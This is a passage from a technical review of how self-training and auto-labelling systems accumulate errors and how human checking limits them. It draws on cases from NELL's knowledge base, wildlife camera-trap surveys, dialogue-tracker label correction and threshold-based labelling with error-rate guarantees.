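Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the overall decline. The easiest facts come first, so later rounds need more accurate components to keep precision the same. NELL also made mistakes that led it to learn further mistakes. In the recurrence, harder facts raise *b*, the share of new errors, and *k* measures mistakes that cause further mistakes. The two effects can't be separated using this run's results, because either would lower precision. Even the card games are ambiguous, because their precision was only 40% in the first period, so the spam was causing errors before much drift could have built up.

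### How "persistent cookies" became a baked good

One error shows how two components with different evidence can agree on the same wrong label. A persistent cookie is a small file that a website stores in a browser. NELL classified it as a baked good in these steps:

1. The knowledge base contained "cookies" as a baked good, which is correct.
2. Many web pages contain phrases such as "cookies are enabled in your browser". The pattern learner therefore adopted "X are enabled in" as a pattern for baked goods.
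3. The pattern learner found "persistent cookies" in the same position and proposed it as a baked good.
4. The word-form classifier had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" are usually baked goods, so it gave the candidate a high probability.
5. Two components now supported the candidate, and the program accepted it permanently.

This could start without a wrong label because the word "cookies" has two meanings. The ambiguity misled both the pattern learner, which used the surrounding words, and the classifier, which used the spelling. This broke co-training's independence condition because, among phrases that don't refer to baked goods, the ones that end in "cookies" are also the ones that appear in sentences about browsers.

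More than one component supported about 57% of the beliefs in the 67-day run. Carlson and colleagues did not measure precision separately for these beliefs, so the run doesn't show how much more likely they were to be correct than beliefs with one confident source. They concluded that the errors of the pattern learner and the word-form classifier were at least somewhat correlated.

A similar mistake spread further, as Mitchell described in the New York Times' *Aiming to Learn as We Do, a Machine Teaches Itself* (2010), reprinted by the blog Moral Machines (2010). After NELL had accepted "Internet cookies" as a baked good, it treated the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies" as evidence of how people write about baked goods. It then found "I deleted my files" and added "files" to the category. "It started this whole avalanche of mistakes," Mitchell said. He removed the error by hand and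 restarted NELL's learning of baked goods.

The exclusion check could have stopped these errors from spreading only if NELL had already placed "Internet cookies" or "files" in a category that excludes baked goods. Because the check relies on what the knowledge base already contains, it cannot catch errors about phrases that are new to it.

### Regular cleaning from the hundredth round

By round 100, the category of emotions had 2,636 members and 490 patterns. The earliest members included shame, guilt and regret, while recent ones included "policy relevance", "practical assistance" and "full support". The early patterns listed by Mitchell and colleagues included "feelings such as X", while the later ones included "Friday expressed X" and "browser with JavaScript X". NELL probably accepted "full support" because officials often express it, just as they express concern, which NELL had correctly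 accepted as an emotion.

From that round on, people checked the knowledge base every ten rounds, spending about five minutes on each of the 182 categories and relations it had at the time. Three quarters of these needed little or no correction and had an estimated precision of 90% or more. The other 45 needed major correction, and the quickest fix was to delete everything the program had added after a certain round and label some negative examples.

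At five minutes each, one pass through all 182 takes about 15 hours. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, an article from autumn 2010, describes checks every two weeks, which averages a little over an hour a day. Carlson and colleagues had planned on 10 to 15 minutes a day.

The precision of the whole knowledge base fell from 90% in January 2010 to 75% in March and 71% in July. In October, after the cleaning had begun, it was 87%. Much of this gain could have come directly from the deletions, so it isn't necessarily strong evidence for human correction. Suppose a knowledge base has 300,000 beliefs and a precision of 71%. If people delete 60,000 recent ones, of which 90% are wrong, precision rises to 86% even if none of the components gets better at reading.

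The deletions would still help later training, since the components would no longer learn from the deleted errors. The team would have had to test the components on new text before and after a cleaning to measure that benefit.

### NELL in 2017

By 2017, seven years later, NELL had 293 categories and 461 relations, and new components that used images, live web searches and learned numerical representations of words. The most important change for error control was that beliefs were no longer permanent. In every round, each component could propose deletions as well as additions, and the program then recalculated its confidence in the affected beliefs. The exclusion and type checks mostly became penalties that strong evidence could outweigh.

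In July 2017 the knowledge base held about 117 million candidate beliefs, of which 3.81 million, or about 3%, had high confidence. A belief had high confidence if one component gave it a score of at least 0.9 or several components proposed it independently, which was close to the original acceptance rule. NELL stored the other 97%, which were vague outputs, without sending them to a person.

People could report errors whenever they noticed them. Over the first 802 rounds they gave 85,088 items of negative feedback, an average of 2.4 a month for each category or relation. Most of it came from project members in the first two years, and later from website visitors and Twitter followers.

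To test whether NELL's reading was improving, the team retrained its components on the knowledge bases from 12 points between rounds 166 and 1,026. The retrained components predicted new members for 18 categories and 13 relations, and people judged about 11,000 of the predictions. Mean average precision, which is higher when correct predictions are near the top of the list, rose over the years while the knowledge base grew by millions of beliefs.

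This score measures the program's ability to find new facts, not the precision of the beliefs it had already accepted. The rise therefore doesn't give an error rate for the 3.81 million high-confidence beliefs and can't be compared directly with the fall from 90% to 57% in 2010.

Accuracy also still varied widely between categories. More than 95% of the thousand most confident predictions were correct for rivers and body parts, but fewer than half were for machine-learning authors. Many of the people wrongly labeled as machine-learning authors were computer scientists from other fields, and NELL had no categories for those fields that it could use to exclude them.

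Some mistakes lasted despite the feedback. NELL correctly identified sports positions such as "quarterback" and "first base", but it was also highly confident that almost any phrase ending in "layer" was one, including "cloud layer" and "defence layer". This was possibly because the word-form classifier looked at the last letters of a phrase, and "player" ends in "layer". If so, deleting "cloud layer" would remove one wrong belief, but the classifier would still rely on that ending.

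Carlson and colleagues had suggested in 2010 that NELL ask people about such clues directly. If a pattern such as "X are enabled in" fits only a few known baked goods, a person can reject it in seconds, which blocks every phrase the pattern would have added.

### How much did the human feedback help?

The best evidence on this comes from the uneven timing of the feedback. Of all the feedback NELL had received by late 2014, 31% came in rounds 100 to 166. *Never-Ending Learning* (2015) reports the precision of NELL's ten most confident new predictions for each of the 31 categories and relations. Precision was relatively high at round 166, lower from round 261 to round 731, and highest in the most recent rounds, at 85%. The team thought the burst of feedback had probably caused the high precision at round 166.

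The test left out every phrase on which people had given feedback, so the peak did not come from counting corrected answers as successes. If feedback did cause the peak, people's corrections must have improved NELL's predictions about other phrases. But there is only one such burst, and there is no measurement from just before it to compare with.

The later improvement is harder to credit to feedback, because people were giving less of it while accuracy rose. New components, more web pages and a larger set of learned rules could all have contributed. But old corrections may have kept helping for years, since their effects stayed in the knowledge base. The team never reported running a second copy of NELL without feedback for comparison.

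The feedback also can't show how many of NELL's beliefs were wrong. People reported errors they happened to notice, in categories that interested them, and rarely confirmed correct beliefs. A fall in the number of reports could mean fewer errors or fewer people looking. NELL couldn't work out how many beliefs were wrong from its own data either, without assumptions about how its components' errors were related. Mitchell points out that a program without human labels can measure whether its outputs are consistent with one another, but not whether they are correct.

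Withholding feedback from a random half of the categories and comparing the two halves would have taken fewer resources than running a second copy. The comparison would probably still have understated the benefit of feedback, because NELL's categories exclude one another and supply one another's negative examples. A correction to baked goods could therefore also have improved categories that received no feedback.

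## Sending only the doubtful inputs to an expert: an ensemble experiment and a wildlife survey

NELL's human feedback came mostly from people who happened to notice an error. A system can instead send the inputs it is unsure about to an expert. Kozal and Woźniak (2023), in *Combining Self-labeling with Selective Sampling*, tested this with a group of classifiers and a simulated expert. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative human and automated identification of wildlife images*, tested it on photographs from a national park in Mozambique.

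### Nine classifiers and an expert with a budget

Kozal and Woźniak's program trains nine small neural networks, each on a different random resample of the same labelled data. Such a group of classifiers is called an ensemble. Inputs then arrive one at a time, and the program handles each of them as follows:

1. Every network labels the input.
2. If more than half of the networks exceed a confidence threshold, and all the confident ones choose the same label, that label becomes a pseudo-label.
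3. Otherwise the program asks the expert, as long as its budget of expert labels lasts. Once the budget is spent, it discards the input.
4. The networks train again with the new label.

With nine networks, the program accepts a label only if at least five are confident and all the confident ones agree. If five are confident that a photograph shows a fox and the other four lean weakly towards "dog", the program accepts "fox". If eight are confident in "fox" and one is confident in "dog", the program sends the photograph to the expert.

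Despite the resampling, the networks learn from largely the same examples, so their errors are probably correlated.

The program also weights each label. An expert's label appears once, on average, in each network's training set. A pseudo-label appears *c* / *τ* times on average, where *c* is the highest confidence any network gave and *τ* is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.96, that is 1.2 times, so the pseudo-label counts for more than an expert's label. When the budget runs out, the program subtracts 1 from *c* / *τ*, which leaves 0.2 in this example. The lower weight limits the damage from the networks' mistakes, which nobody corrects from then on.

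### How the training set drifted towards the easy class

Before testing the full method, Kozal and Woźniak ran a simpler version on artificial data. A single network started with 300 labelled points and received 3,000 more. They kept the network's label for a point when its confidence was above 0.95 and sent the point to the expert when its confidence was below 0.7.

In two tests, the mix of classes in the training set shifted even though the expert was always right. In the first, three classes were equally common but one was easier to recognise, and that class grew from a third of the training set to about 40%. In the second, two classes started at a ratio of 1 to 4, and after about 800 points the ratio was closer to 1 to 5.

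The expert's labels don't prevent the drift because they cover only the least confident points. Points with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.95 get no label at all, and most of them belong to the harder classes. Suppose 1,000 points of each class arrive, with these results:

| | Easy class | Each hard class |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Above 0.95, pseudo-label | 950 | 550 |
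| Below 0.7, expert's label | 0 | 150 |
| In between, no label | 50 | 300 |
| Total in the training set | 1,050 | 800 |

The easy class then makes up 1,050 of 2,650 examples, or 40%, even if every label is correct. Sending everything below 0.95 to the expert would keep the classes balanced, but it would take 950 questions instead of 300.

The full method has no such gap between its two thresholds. While the budget lasts, either the program or an expert labels every input, so the class shares can shift only through wrong labels. Once the budget is spent, the program discards vague inputs and the drift can start again.

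To counter it, Kozal and Woźniak added a class filter. Before accepting a pseudo-label, the program checks the most recent labels in the training set (the last 50 in the artificial tests) and drops the input if the predicted class already has more than its equal share. With three classes, an equal share of 50 is 16.7, so a new "fox" pseudo-label gets in only if at most 16 of the last 50 labels are "fox". The filter never blocks an expert's label. It kept the three equal classes equal and made the unequal pair more balanced over time.

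The filter assumes that equal shares are desirable. If 80% of the animals in a forest really are foxes, it throws away many correct fox labels.

### Mixed results on eight datasets

Kozal and Woźniak then compared the full method with eight other ways of choosing which inputs to send to the expert, none of which used pseudo-labels. They used eight public datasets, on subjects such as wine quality, bank marketing and chess positions, with the original labels standing in for the expert. The measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. These are the results when the expert could label up to 30% of the inputs:

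| Dataset | With pseudo-labels | Best other method | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery | 0.338 | 0.396 | 0.325 |
| Mushroom | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.633 |
| Wine | 0.451 | 0.461 | 0.439 |
| Abalone | 0.190 | 0.187 | 0.178 |
| Adult | 0.763 | 0.768 | 0.729 |
| Bank marketing | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.703 |
| Firewall | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Chess | 0.655 | 0.662 | 0.630 |

Across all eight datasets and five budgets, the method was best or joint best in 11 of 40 comparisons, and most differences were smaller than the variation between runs. On the four large datasets, it was the sole winner in only 4 of 20 comparisons, although Kozal and Woźniak conclude that it does better than other methods on large datasets. The clear failure was on the nursery data, which has three large classes and one small one. Kozal and Woźniak suspect the class filter discarded too many examples there.

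They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the wine data. Without pseudo-labels, balanced accuracy changed from 0.415 to 0.417 with 100 starting examples, from 0.432 to 0.442 with 500, and from 0.451 to 0.446 with 1,000. All three changes are within the variation between runs, so the pseudo-labels made no measurable difference, and nearly all of the method's benefit came from the expert's labels.

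Wrong pseudo-labels also did little harm. With 500 starting examples, removing the class filter raised the share of wrong labels in the training set by nearly 20 percentage points, but final accuracy barely changed. Kozal and Woźniak suggest that neural networks tolerate some label noise.

### The Gorongosa wildlife survey

Miao and colleagues had a more practical reason to combine the two kinds of label, which was to save experts' time. Sixty automatic cameras in Gorongosa National Park took 630,544 photographs between 2016 and 2019. The researchers estimate that one trained expert needs about 200 working days to label a million photographs.

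They sorted the photographs into 55 categories, mostly species but also "ghost" for empty pictures. To imitate a survey that grows over time, they split the photographs from the 41 most common categories into two groups. The first group contained 26 categories, and the second contained those 26 plus 15 new ones. They set aside the 14 least common categories as "unknown". The split was random and both groups came from the same cameras and years, so the second group was easier to classify than a real new season would have been.

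A network trained on the first group then labelled the second group's training photographs. It accepted 78.7% of its own labels, of which 92.4% were right. For every 1,000 photographs, this means:

- 213 go to people
- 727 enter the training set with a correct pseudo-label
- 60 enter with a wrong one.

The 7.6% error rate on accepted predictions may be slightly too high, because the labels used for checking came from students and volunteers. When wildlife experts re-examined some confident predictions that contradicted those labels, they often judged the network correct. One picture labelled "warthog" contained no warthog, but the vervet monkey the network had predicted was in the corner.

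The pseudo-labels were not permanent, because Miao and colleagues retrained the network in three rounds and let it relabel the accepted photographs between rounds.

### Species that the network had never seen

The system sent 75.7% of the photographs of new species to an expert. It mislabeled the rest because the network knew only the 26 categories from the first period.

People received 157 of the 165 slender mongoose photographs, but only 128 of the 235 aardvark photographs and 48 of the 99 samango monkey photographs. The network may have misclassified many of the samangos as vervet monkeys or baboons, which it had already been trained to recognize.

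The survey initially misnamed about a quarter of the photographs of new species. These mistakes barely affect the overall error rate, because they amount to only about 4 in every 1,000 photographs, and new species made up less than 2% of the total. But a newcomer can be the most important animal in a survey, because it may be an invasive species or one returning after local extinction.

The system would have missed many more with ordinary confidence scores. A network gives each category a raw score, and the usual formula turns these into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores. Raw scores of 10, 4 and 3 for fox, dog and cat give "fox" a probability of 99.7%, and so do scores of 4, −2 and −3. But the lower scores may mean the animal doesn't look much like any of the three.

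Miao and colleagues used a measure that keeps this information, called the energy score. With its sign reversed, so that higher means more confident, it is

*T* × ln Σ e^(*score* / *T*),

where the sum covers all categories and *T* is a constant. With *T* = 1, the two sets of scores above give 10.0 and 4.0. A threshold of 7 would accept the first photograph and escalate the second.

They compared the two measures on photographs from the 14 categories they had set aside:

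| | Ordinary confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on known categories | 80.9% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy of accepted labels | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| Unknown categories escalated | 59.3% | 90.1% |

At almost the same coverage and accuracy, the energy score caught far more unknown animals. The comparison overstates its advantage, however, because the researchers had used other photographs from the same 14 categories to train the network to give unknown animals a low score. The 75.7% for the 15 new species is a better indication of how well it detects truly unfamiliar animals. After the second period's retraining, the energy score's lead on the 14 categories was smaller, at 82.6% against 70.5%.

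### Accuracy after retraining

Miao and colleagues compared the retrained network with one that learned from human labels for every photograph in the second group. The last row of the table weights each category by its number of training photographs:

| | People label everything | People label 21.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 41 categories | 75.8% | 77.2% |
| Average over the 15 new categories | 63.9% | 68.1% |
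| Weighted by number of photographs | about 88% | about 82% |

The network with mixed labels was more accurate on many rare species and less accurate on common ones. Accuracy rose from 45% to 60% on servals, which had 41 photographs, but fell from 87.4% to 79.7% on warthogs, which had 17,400. This network would be better for finding rare cats, but it would misidentify more animals in a count of the whole park.

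The gain on rare species may have come from the pseudo-labels, from an extra component that helps the network learn rare categories, or from both. The network trained with mixed labels had this component, and the fully labelled one did not. With neither the pseudo-labels nor the component, average accuracy was 69.2%. The researchers did not test the two separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

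The system then labelled 623,333 new photographs from the same cameras and again accepted 78.7% of its labels, or about 490,000. Two experts checked a random sample of 1,000 accepted labels and found 88.6% correct, which implies that about 56,000 of the accepted labels were wrong, give or take 10,000. At the researchers' estimated speed, labelling everything by hand would have taken about 125 working days, and labelling only the escalated photographs about 27. The real saving is probably smaller, since many escalated photographs show animals half hidden or in the dark.

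Two species had appeared in the park since the earlier photographs were taken. The system sent an expert 20 of 24 pictures of African wild dogs, which conservationists had reintroduced, and 4 of 5 pictures of leopards, which had returned on their own.

Miao and colleagues recommend repeating the random check regularly so that errors don't build up through retraining. A check of 1,000 labels measures the overall error rate well but gives little information about rare species. On the second group's test photographs, 91.3% of the accepted waterbuck labels were right, but only 61.1% of those for banded mongooses, a species that a random sample might miss entirely.

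### When volunteers make the labels worse

So far, people's labels have counted as correct. In *Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications*, Huebner, Palmer and Packer (2024) tested that assumption on pictures from Serengeti National Park in Tanzania. A classifier labelled every picture first, and volunteers on the website Zooniverse then voted on the species. The number of votes a picture needed depended partly on the classifier's confidence. For example, if it labelled a picture "wildebeest" with 80% confidence, five volunteers confirming the label were enough. Most other species needed ten or more votes, and the research team decided when there was no consensus.

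Professional ecologists had labelled 5,314 of the sightings for comparison. The classifier alone was wrong on 34.89% of them, and the classifier and volunteers together were wrong on 8.73%. The classifier's error rate was high partly because the sample included every available picture of rare species. The volunteers helped most with animals that had few training pictures but are easy for people to recognise. For caracals, wild cats that the classifier often mistook for lions, the error rate fell from 83% to 3%.

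The volunteers lowered the error rate for 42 of 44 species and raised it for the other two:

| Species | Classifier alone | With volunteers | Common mistake by volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aardwolf | 37.19% | 44.63% | striped hyena |
| Thomson's gazelle | 7.24% | 9.5% | Grant's gazelle or impala |

The percentages fit 45 and 54 errors in 121 aardwolf sightings, and 16 and 21 errors in 221 gazelle sightings, so the evidence that volunteers did harm rests on about 14 extra errors. But Huebner and colleagues plausibly suggest that volunteers mistake aardwolves for striped hyenas because they are keen to see a striped hyena.

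Voting corrects mistakes that volunteers make independently, but it makes shared mistakes worse. Suppose 15 people choose between two species. If each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 95% of the time. If a misleading picture lowers each person's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right 21% of the time.

A classifier retrained on these votes would learn to label many aardwolves as striped hyenas. It could then become more confident in the mistake, and under Huebner and colleagues' rules a confident label can need fewer votes. They recommend that researchers themselves review species with known look-alikes and any picture on which fewer than 60% of volunteers agree.

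A model's suggestions may also sway reviewers, sometimes helpfully. Sharpe, Hill and colleagues (2025) report in *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera‐trap data* that AI made volunteers more accurate.

### CAMEL: a model that also checks the expert

*A Confidence-based Acquisition Model for Self-supervised Active Learning and Label Correction* (van Niekerk, Geishauser and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called CAMEL that also checks human labels, since these can be wrong. The main test used written conversations in which a customer books restaurants, hotels and trains. After every message, a program called a tracker has to record everything the customer has asked for so far, such as the type of food, the price and the day.

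A single conversation needs many labels, and the tracker finds most of them easy. CAMEL therefore escalates only part of each conversation:

1. The tracker learns from a small labelled set, here 5% of the conversations.
2. It picks conversations that contain at least one label with low confidence.
3. An expert supplies those labels, and the tracker supplies the rest.
4. The tracker trains on both and repeats the process.

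CAMEL reached 95% of the accuracy of full training with 16% of the expert labels. It did not reduce the number of conversations it needed, so the expert would still have had to read many of them for context. The "expert" labels in this test were the dataset's existing labels, which came from paid online workers and contain many errors.

A small additional network estimates the chance that a label is right, using the tracker's probability for that label and measures of how much ten versions of the tracker disagree. This confidence estimate was better calibrated than that of a standard alternative, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 9.7 percentage points instead of 17.2.

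An extended version of CAMEL also estimates the chance that a human label is right. It trains a second tracker on deliberately wrong labels to learn what mistakes look like, then compares the two trackers' uncertainty about each human label. In one conversation, a customer asked for moderately priced Chinese food, and the worker also recorded "Tuesday", which nobody had mentioned. CAMEL gave that label 11% confidence. In another, the worker wrote a train's arrival time as 21:20 instead of 21:30, and CAMEL gave the label 1%.

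Van Niekerk and colleagues tried several ways of using these estimates. They trained trackers on the resulting labels and measured how often each tracker had every detail right, using a test set that other researchers had corrected by hand:

| What happens to doubtful human labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6% |
| The tracker replaces them immediately, while it is still learning | 37.3% |
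| The system flags them, and the finished tracker replaces them | 63.4% |
| A tracker trained on the whole dataset replaces them | 63.3% |

Immediate correction failed badly because CAMEL asks the expert only about labels the tracker is unsure of. The tracker's own answers are least reliable on those labels, so replacing the expert's answers with them defeats the purpose of asking. Waiting until the end of training to make corrections gave a gain of less than two percentage points.

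The extended version can also leave the doubtful human labels out of training instead of replacing them. This did not significantly improve the tracker while it was learning, but it made the later corrections more reliable. An animal survey could use the same check to send a suspicious "striped hyena" label to a second expert.

### Correct labels can also make a classifier worse

Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* that retraining can fail even when every label is correct. They followed 546 camera traps, each for at least six months. They started with BioCLIP 2, a network that can name more than 800,000 species without any local training. After each period, they retrained it on all the labelled pictures the same camera had taken so far, then tested it on pictures from the next period.

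At 20 representative cameras, the untouched network had an average accuracy of 75.8% across species. Retraining lowered this to 53.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop to imbalance, since the two most common species at a camera account for about 71% of its pictures, and to change over time, because animals move and vegetation grows. Imbalance can lower accuracy even when change plays little part. Even networks trained on pictures from every period did worse than the untouched one at 214 of the 546 cameras.

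This qualifies the Gorongosa result, because an expert who labels every vague picture correctly can still leave a training set dominated by two species. Jeon and colleagues got better results by using a loss that accounts for the number of examples of each species and by adjusting only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Average accuracy rose to 82.2%, and the retrained network beat the original at 15 of the 20 cameras.

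They also looked for a way to tell in advance whether a round of retraining would help. A rule based on the network's confidence did about as well as guessing. A safer approach is to test each new model before using it. *ShadowWolf* (Dede and Förster, 2025), a wolf-detection system, retrains on its own detections after volunteers have voted on them. The new model replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of 1,140 hand-labelled pictures. Those pictures come from two German wildlife parks, so a model could pass the test and still do badly in a different landscape.

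### Keeping automatic labels out of the evidence

Another option is never to learn from automatic labels. In *Resolve, Clear, or Defer*, Potlapally, Brunda Yogananda and colleagues (2026) built a system that counts only expert-reviewed pictures as evidence. It retrains no networks and uses existing ones to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that it can measure how similar two pictures are.

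In each round, an expert labels 50 detections, up to a total of 800. The program then compares every remaining detection with its nearest reviewed examples, usually between five and eleven of them:

- If more than two thirds are of one species, and the detection is similar enough to at least one example of it, the program assigns that species.
- If not, and more than two thirds of the nearest examples are background, such as a branch or a rock, the program discards the detection. A different network measures similarity for this step.
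- In all other cases, the detection waits for the next round or for an expert.

In one aerial picture, the program recognised a Przewalski's horse because four of its five nearest examples were of that species. It deferred another horse in the same scene, which had only two such examples among its nearest five. When Potlapally and colleagues forced the program to decide such cases, it misidentified more species and discarded more real animals in all five runs.

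A wrong automatic label in this system remains a single error because automatic labels cannot influence one another, so *k* is zero for them in the recurrence for repeated self-training. An expert's mistake can still spread to similar pictures. The networks also learn nothing from thousands of correct automatic labels, but that loss may be small, judging by Kozal and Woźniak's test on the wine data.

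### What happens to the pictures that nobody labels

Many surveys have no expert time to review unclear pictures, so they leave them out. Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*, warn that this can remove whole sites from a study and bias its results. They studied deer in North Carolina, using a network to score each animal's body condition from 1 (very thin) to 5 (plump). If thin deer tend to get low-confidence scores, a confidence threshold removes a larger share of them, and the herd looks healthier than it is.

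Cohen and colleagues keep every picture. Their statistical model treats a deer's true condition as unknown, and both the network's and the human scores as imperfect measurements of it. The model uses a few human scores to estimate how the network's confidence relates to the truth, so uncertain pictures still contribute, but with less weight. The dataset had network scores for 104,464 pictures and human scores for only 92.

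Some studies may not need an expert to review every unclear picture. Washington State University's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026) describes a comparison of fully automatic and human labels for cameras in Washington state, Montana and Guatemala. For most species, both sets of labels led to nearly the same ecological conclusions. This is probably because a common animal passes a camera many times, so a few wrong labels rarely change whether it seems to live there. But a single wrong label can make a rare animal seem to live where it doesn't. Conservation teams that use DeepForestVision, a classifier for African rainforests, can therefore have people concentrate on rare species and uncertain classifications, as The Applied Ecologist's *Turning camera-trap overload into actionable wildlife monitoring in African rainforests* (2026) explains. Checking every record labeled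 as a rare species, including the confident ones, also catches common animals that the classifier has mistaken for it, but not rare animals that it has confidently labeled as common ones.

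## Automatic labelling with a limit on the error rate

In the Gorongosa survey, the researchers learned the error rate among accepted labels only after experts had checked a sample of them. Some systems instead have people check a sample first, then use their answers to choose a threshold that should keep this error rate below a set limit.

### Finding the threshold with a checked sample

Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth is a commercial service of this kind, now closed to new customers. AWS's *Automate data labeling* describes how it classifies images and text:

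1. People label a random sample of the collection. Part of it trains a classifier, and the rest becomes the checked sample, which is 20% of a collection with fewer than 5,000 items and 10% of a larger one.
2. The classifier labels the checked sample. The system compares these labels with the human ones and looks for a confidence threshold above which at least 95% of them match.
3. The system accepts the classifier's label for every other item above the threshold.
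4. People label some of the low-confidence items, and the classifier trains again with these labels added. The process repeats from step 2 until every item has a label or the budget for human labels runs out.

Suppose a customer has 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of them in the checked sample, with these results:

| Threshold | Checked photographs above it | Wrong labels among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
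| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| 0.90 | 550 | 22 | 4% |
| 0.85 | 650 | 39 | 6% |

The lowest threshold that meets a 5% limit is 0.90, which would accept about 55% of the other photographs. The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated, because the system counts actual mistakes at each threshold. FixMatch uses a fixed threshold of 0.95 without this check.

Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, analysed systems of this type. After each round, their system removes accepted items from the pool. It also removes items above the threshold from the checked sample, so that the sample still resembles the remaining pool. The classifier trains only on human labels, so a wrong machine label can't cause more mistakes in later rounds, but it can still do harm when someone trains another model on the finished dataset.

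### How a poor classifier can label most of the data

Vishwakarma and colleagues showed that the classifier doesn't have to be good overall. In their example, the two classes are rings, one inside the other, and the classifier can only draw a straight line, so it can't separate them. Active learning produced a classifier that got about half the points wrong. With a confidence threshold, it made few mistakes but labelled only about a quarter of the points. Threshold-based auto-labelling labelled nearly all the points, with an error rate below 1%.

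It succeeded because it removed the accepted points and trained a new classifier on the rest. A straight line can cut off a slice of the outer ring that contains no points from the inner one. The system accepts the labels in this slice because the checked sample shows that they are right. The next line only has to cut a slice off what is left.

### When checking uses up the saving

The amount of checking needed varies greatly between tasks. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, which are either positive or negative, and on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They allowed up to 500 human labels for training on the reviews and 10,000 on the photographs:

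| Task | Error limit | Checked sample | Accepted error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5% | 200 | 2.3% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 5% | 1,000 | 1.6% | 70% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10% | 2,000 | – | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10% | 6,000 | 10.6% | 10% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10% | 10,000 | 9.0% | 32% |

The system set a separate threshold for each class, so 2,000 checked photographs gave it only about ten per class, probably too few for it to accept anything. With 10,000 checked photographs, a pool of 90,000 would get about 29,000 machine labels but require 20,000 human ones, and more than half the pool would still have no label. The checked sample doesn't have to grow with the collection, so people would label a smaller share of a million photographs. For a collection of 15,000, labelling everything by hand would take fewer human labels.

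For these results, the system added a safety margin to the measured error rate before comparing it with the limit. Without the margin, coverage on Tiny-ImageNet rose to 44%, but the error rate was 13.4%, well over the limit. A system that tries many thresholds and takes the lowest that passes tends to pick one where the checked sample happened to contain few mistakes.

Vishwakarma and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the accepted error rate. Leaving out constant factors, it is an average over the rounds of

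*e* + complexity + √(ln(8*r* / *δ*) / *n*),

plus terms that shrink as the system accepts more labels. Here *e* is the error rate measured on the checked sample, *n* is the number of checked items in the round, *r* is the number of rounds and *δ* is the chance that the limit fails. The complexity term is larger for types of classifier that can fit random labels more easily.

The possible gap between the measured and true error rates shrinks with the square root of the number of checked items, so halving the gap takes four times as many. For example, if 5% of labels above a threshold are wrong, a sample of 400 typically gives an estimate within 1.1 percentage points of the true rate, and a sample of 1,600 gives one within about 0.5. A better analysis would not remove the need for large samples, because Vishwakarma and colleagues proved that with too few checked items, the true error rate has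 at least a one in four chance of exceeding the measured rate by more than the allowed gap.

The constants make the limit too loose for planning. With five rounds that each accept half of the remaining items, guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points would require checking at least hundreds of thousands of items. In simulations, the worst errors shrank at a similar rate to the limit but were much smaller.

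### Training a better confidence score

A threshold works well only if right and wrong labels get different scores. In *Pearls from Pebbles*, Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a network to 55% accuracy on 4,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They then ran one round of auto-labelling with a 5% limit on the error rate. Using the network's own confidence scores, the system accepted only 2.9% of the labels, and 10% of those were wrong. A standard calibration method raised the share of labels accepted to 4.9%, but it also raised the error rate to 14%.

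Calibration alone doesn't ensure that a confidence threshold can separate right labels from wrong ones. A classifier that is right 55% of the time and always reports 55% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold accepts either all of its labels or none of them.

The researchers' method, Colander, splits the checked sample in two. On one half, it trains a small additional network that reads the classifier's last two layers and produces a new score. Training minimises

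−coverage + λ × accepted error rate,

where λ sets how much errors count. An item is either accepted or not, which gives the training algorithm nothing to adjust gradually, so Colander replaces this choice with a smooth S-shaped curve. It then sets the thresholds on the other half, because thresholds chosen on the half used for training could look better than they are.

In the CIFAR-10 example, Colander accepted 50% of the labels with an error rate of 3.4%. The classifier was right on only 55 of every 100 photographs, and Colander found about 48 of them. Over all rounds, with the same 5% limit, the results were:

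| Dataset | Original confidence: error rate | Coverage | Colander: error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.1% | 85% | 4.2% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 14% | 3.0% | 79% |
| News posts, 20 topics | 6.0% | 48% | 2.5% | 81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 11.1% | 33% | 1.4% | 59% |

Colander still needs many human labels. For CIFAR-10, the researchers allowed up to 10,000 for training, 8,000 for the checked sample and 2,000 for choosing settings, out of 50,000 photographs. It is also not proven to keep the error rate below the limit, and labelling with the original confidence scores exceeded the limit on two of the four datasets despite the same safety margin.

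### Conformal Labeling: comparing new labels with known mistakes

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) proposes Conformal Labeling, a method with a provable limit on the error rate. It works with any fixed model, including a language model that the user can't retrain. The user needs only a checked sample and an uncertainty score for each label, such as one minus the confidence.

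The method compares each new label with the mistakes in the checked sample. If the model is more certain about a new label than about nearly all its known mistakes, the new label is probably right. The method expresses this as a p-value:

*p* = (*a* + *u*) / (*n*₀ + 1).

Here *n*₀ is the number of known mistakes, *a* is the number of those with lower uncertainty than the new label, and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. If some known mistakes have the same uncertainty as the new label, the formula multiplies *u* by one plus the number of ties. A small p-value is evidence that the label is right.

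The method then sorts the *m* new labels by p-value and finds the largest *j* for which the *j*th smallest p-value is at most

*α* × (*j* / *m*) × (*n* + 1) / (*n*₀ + 1),

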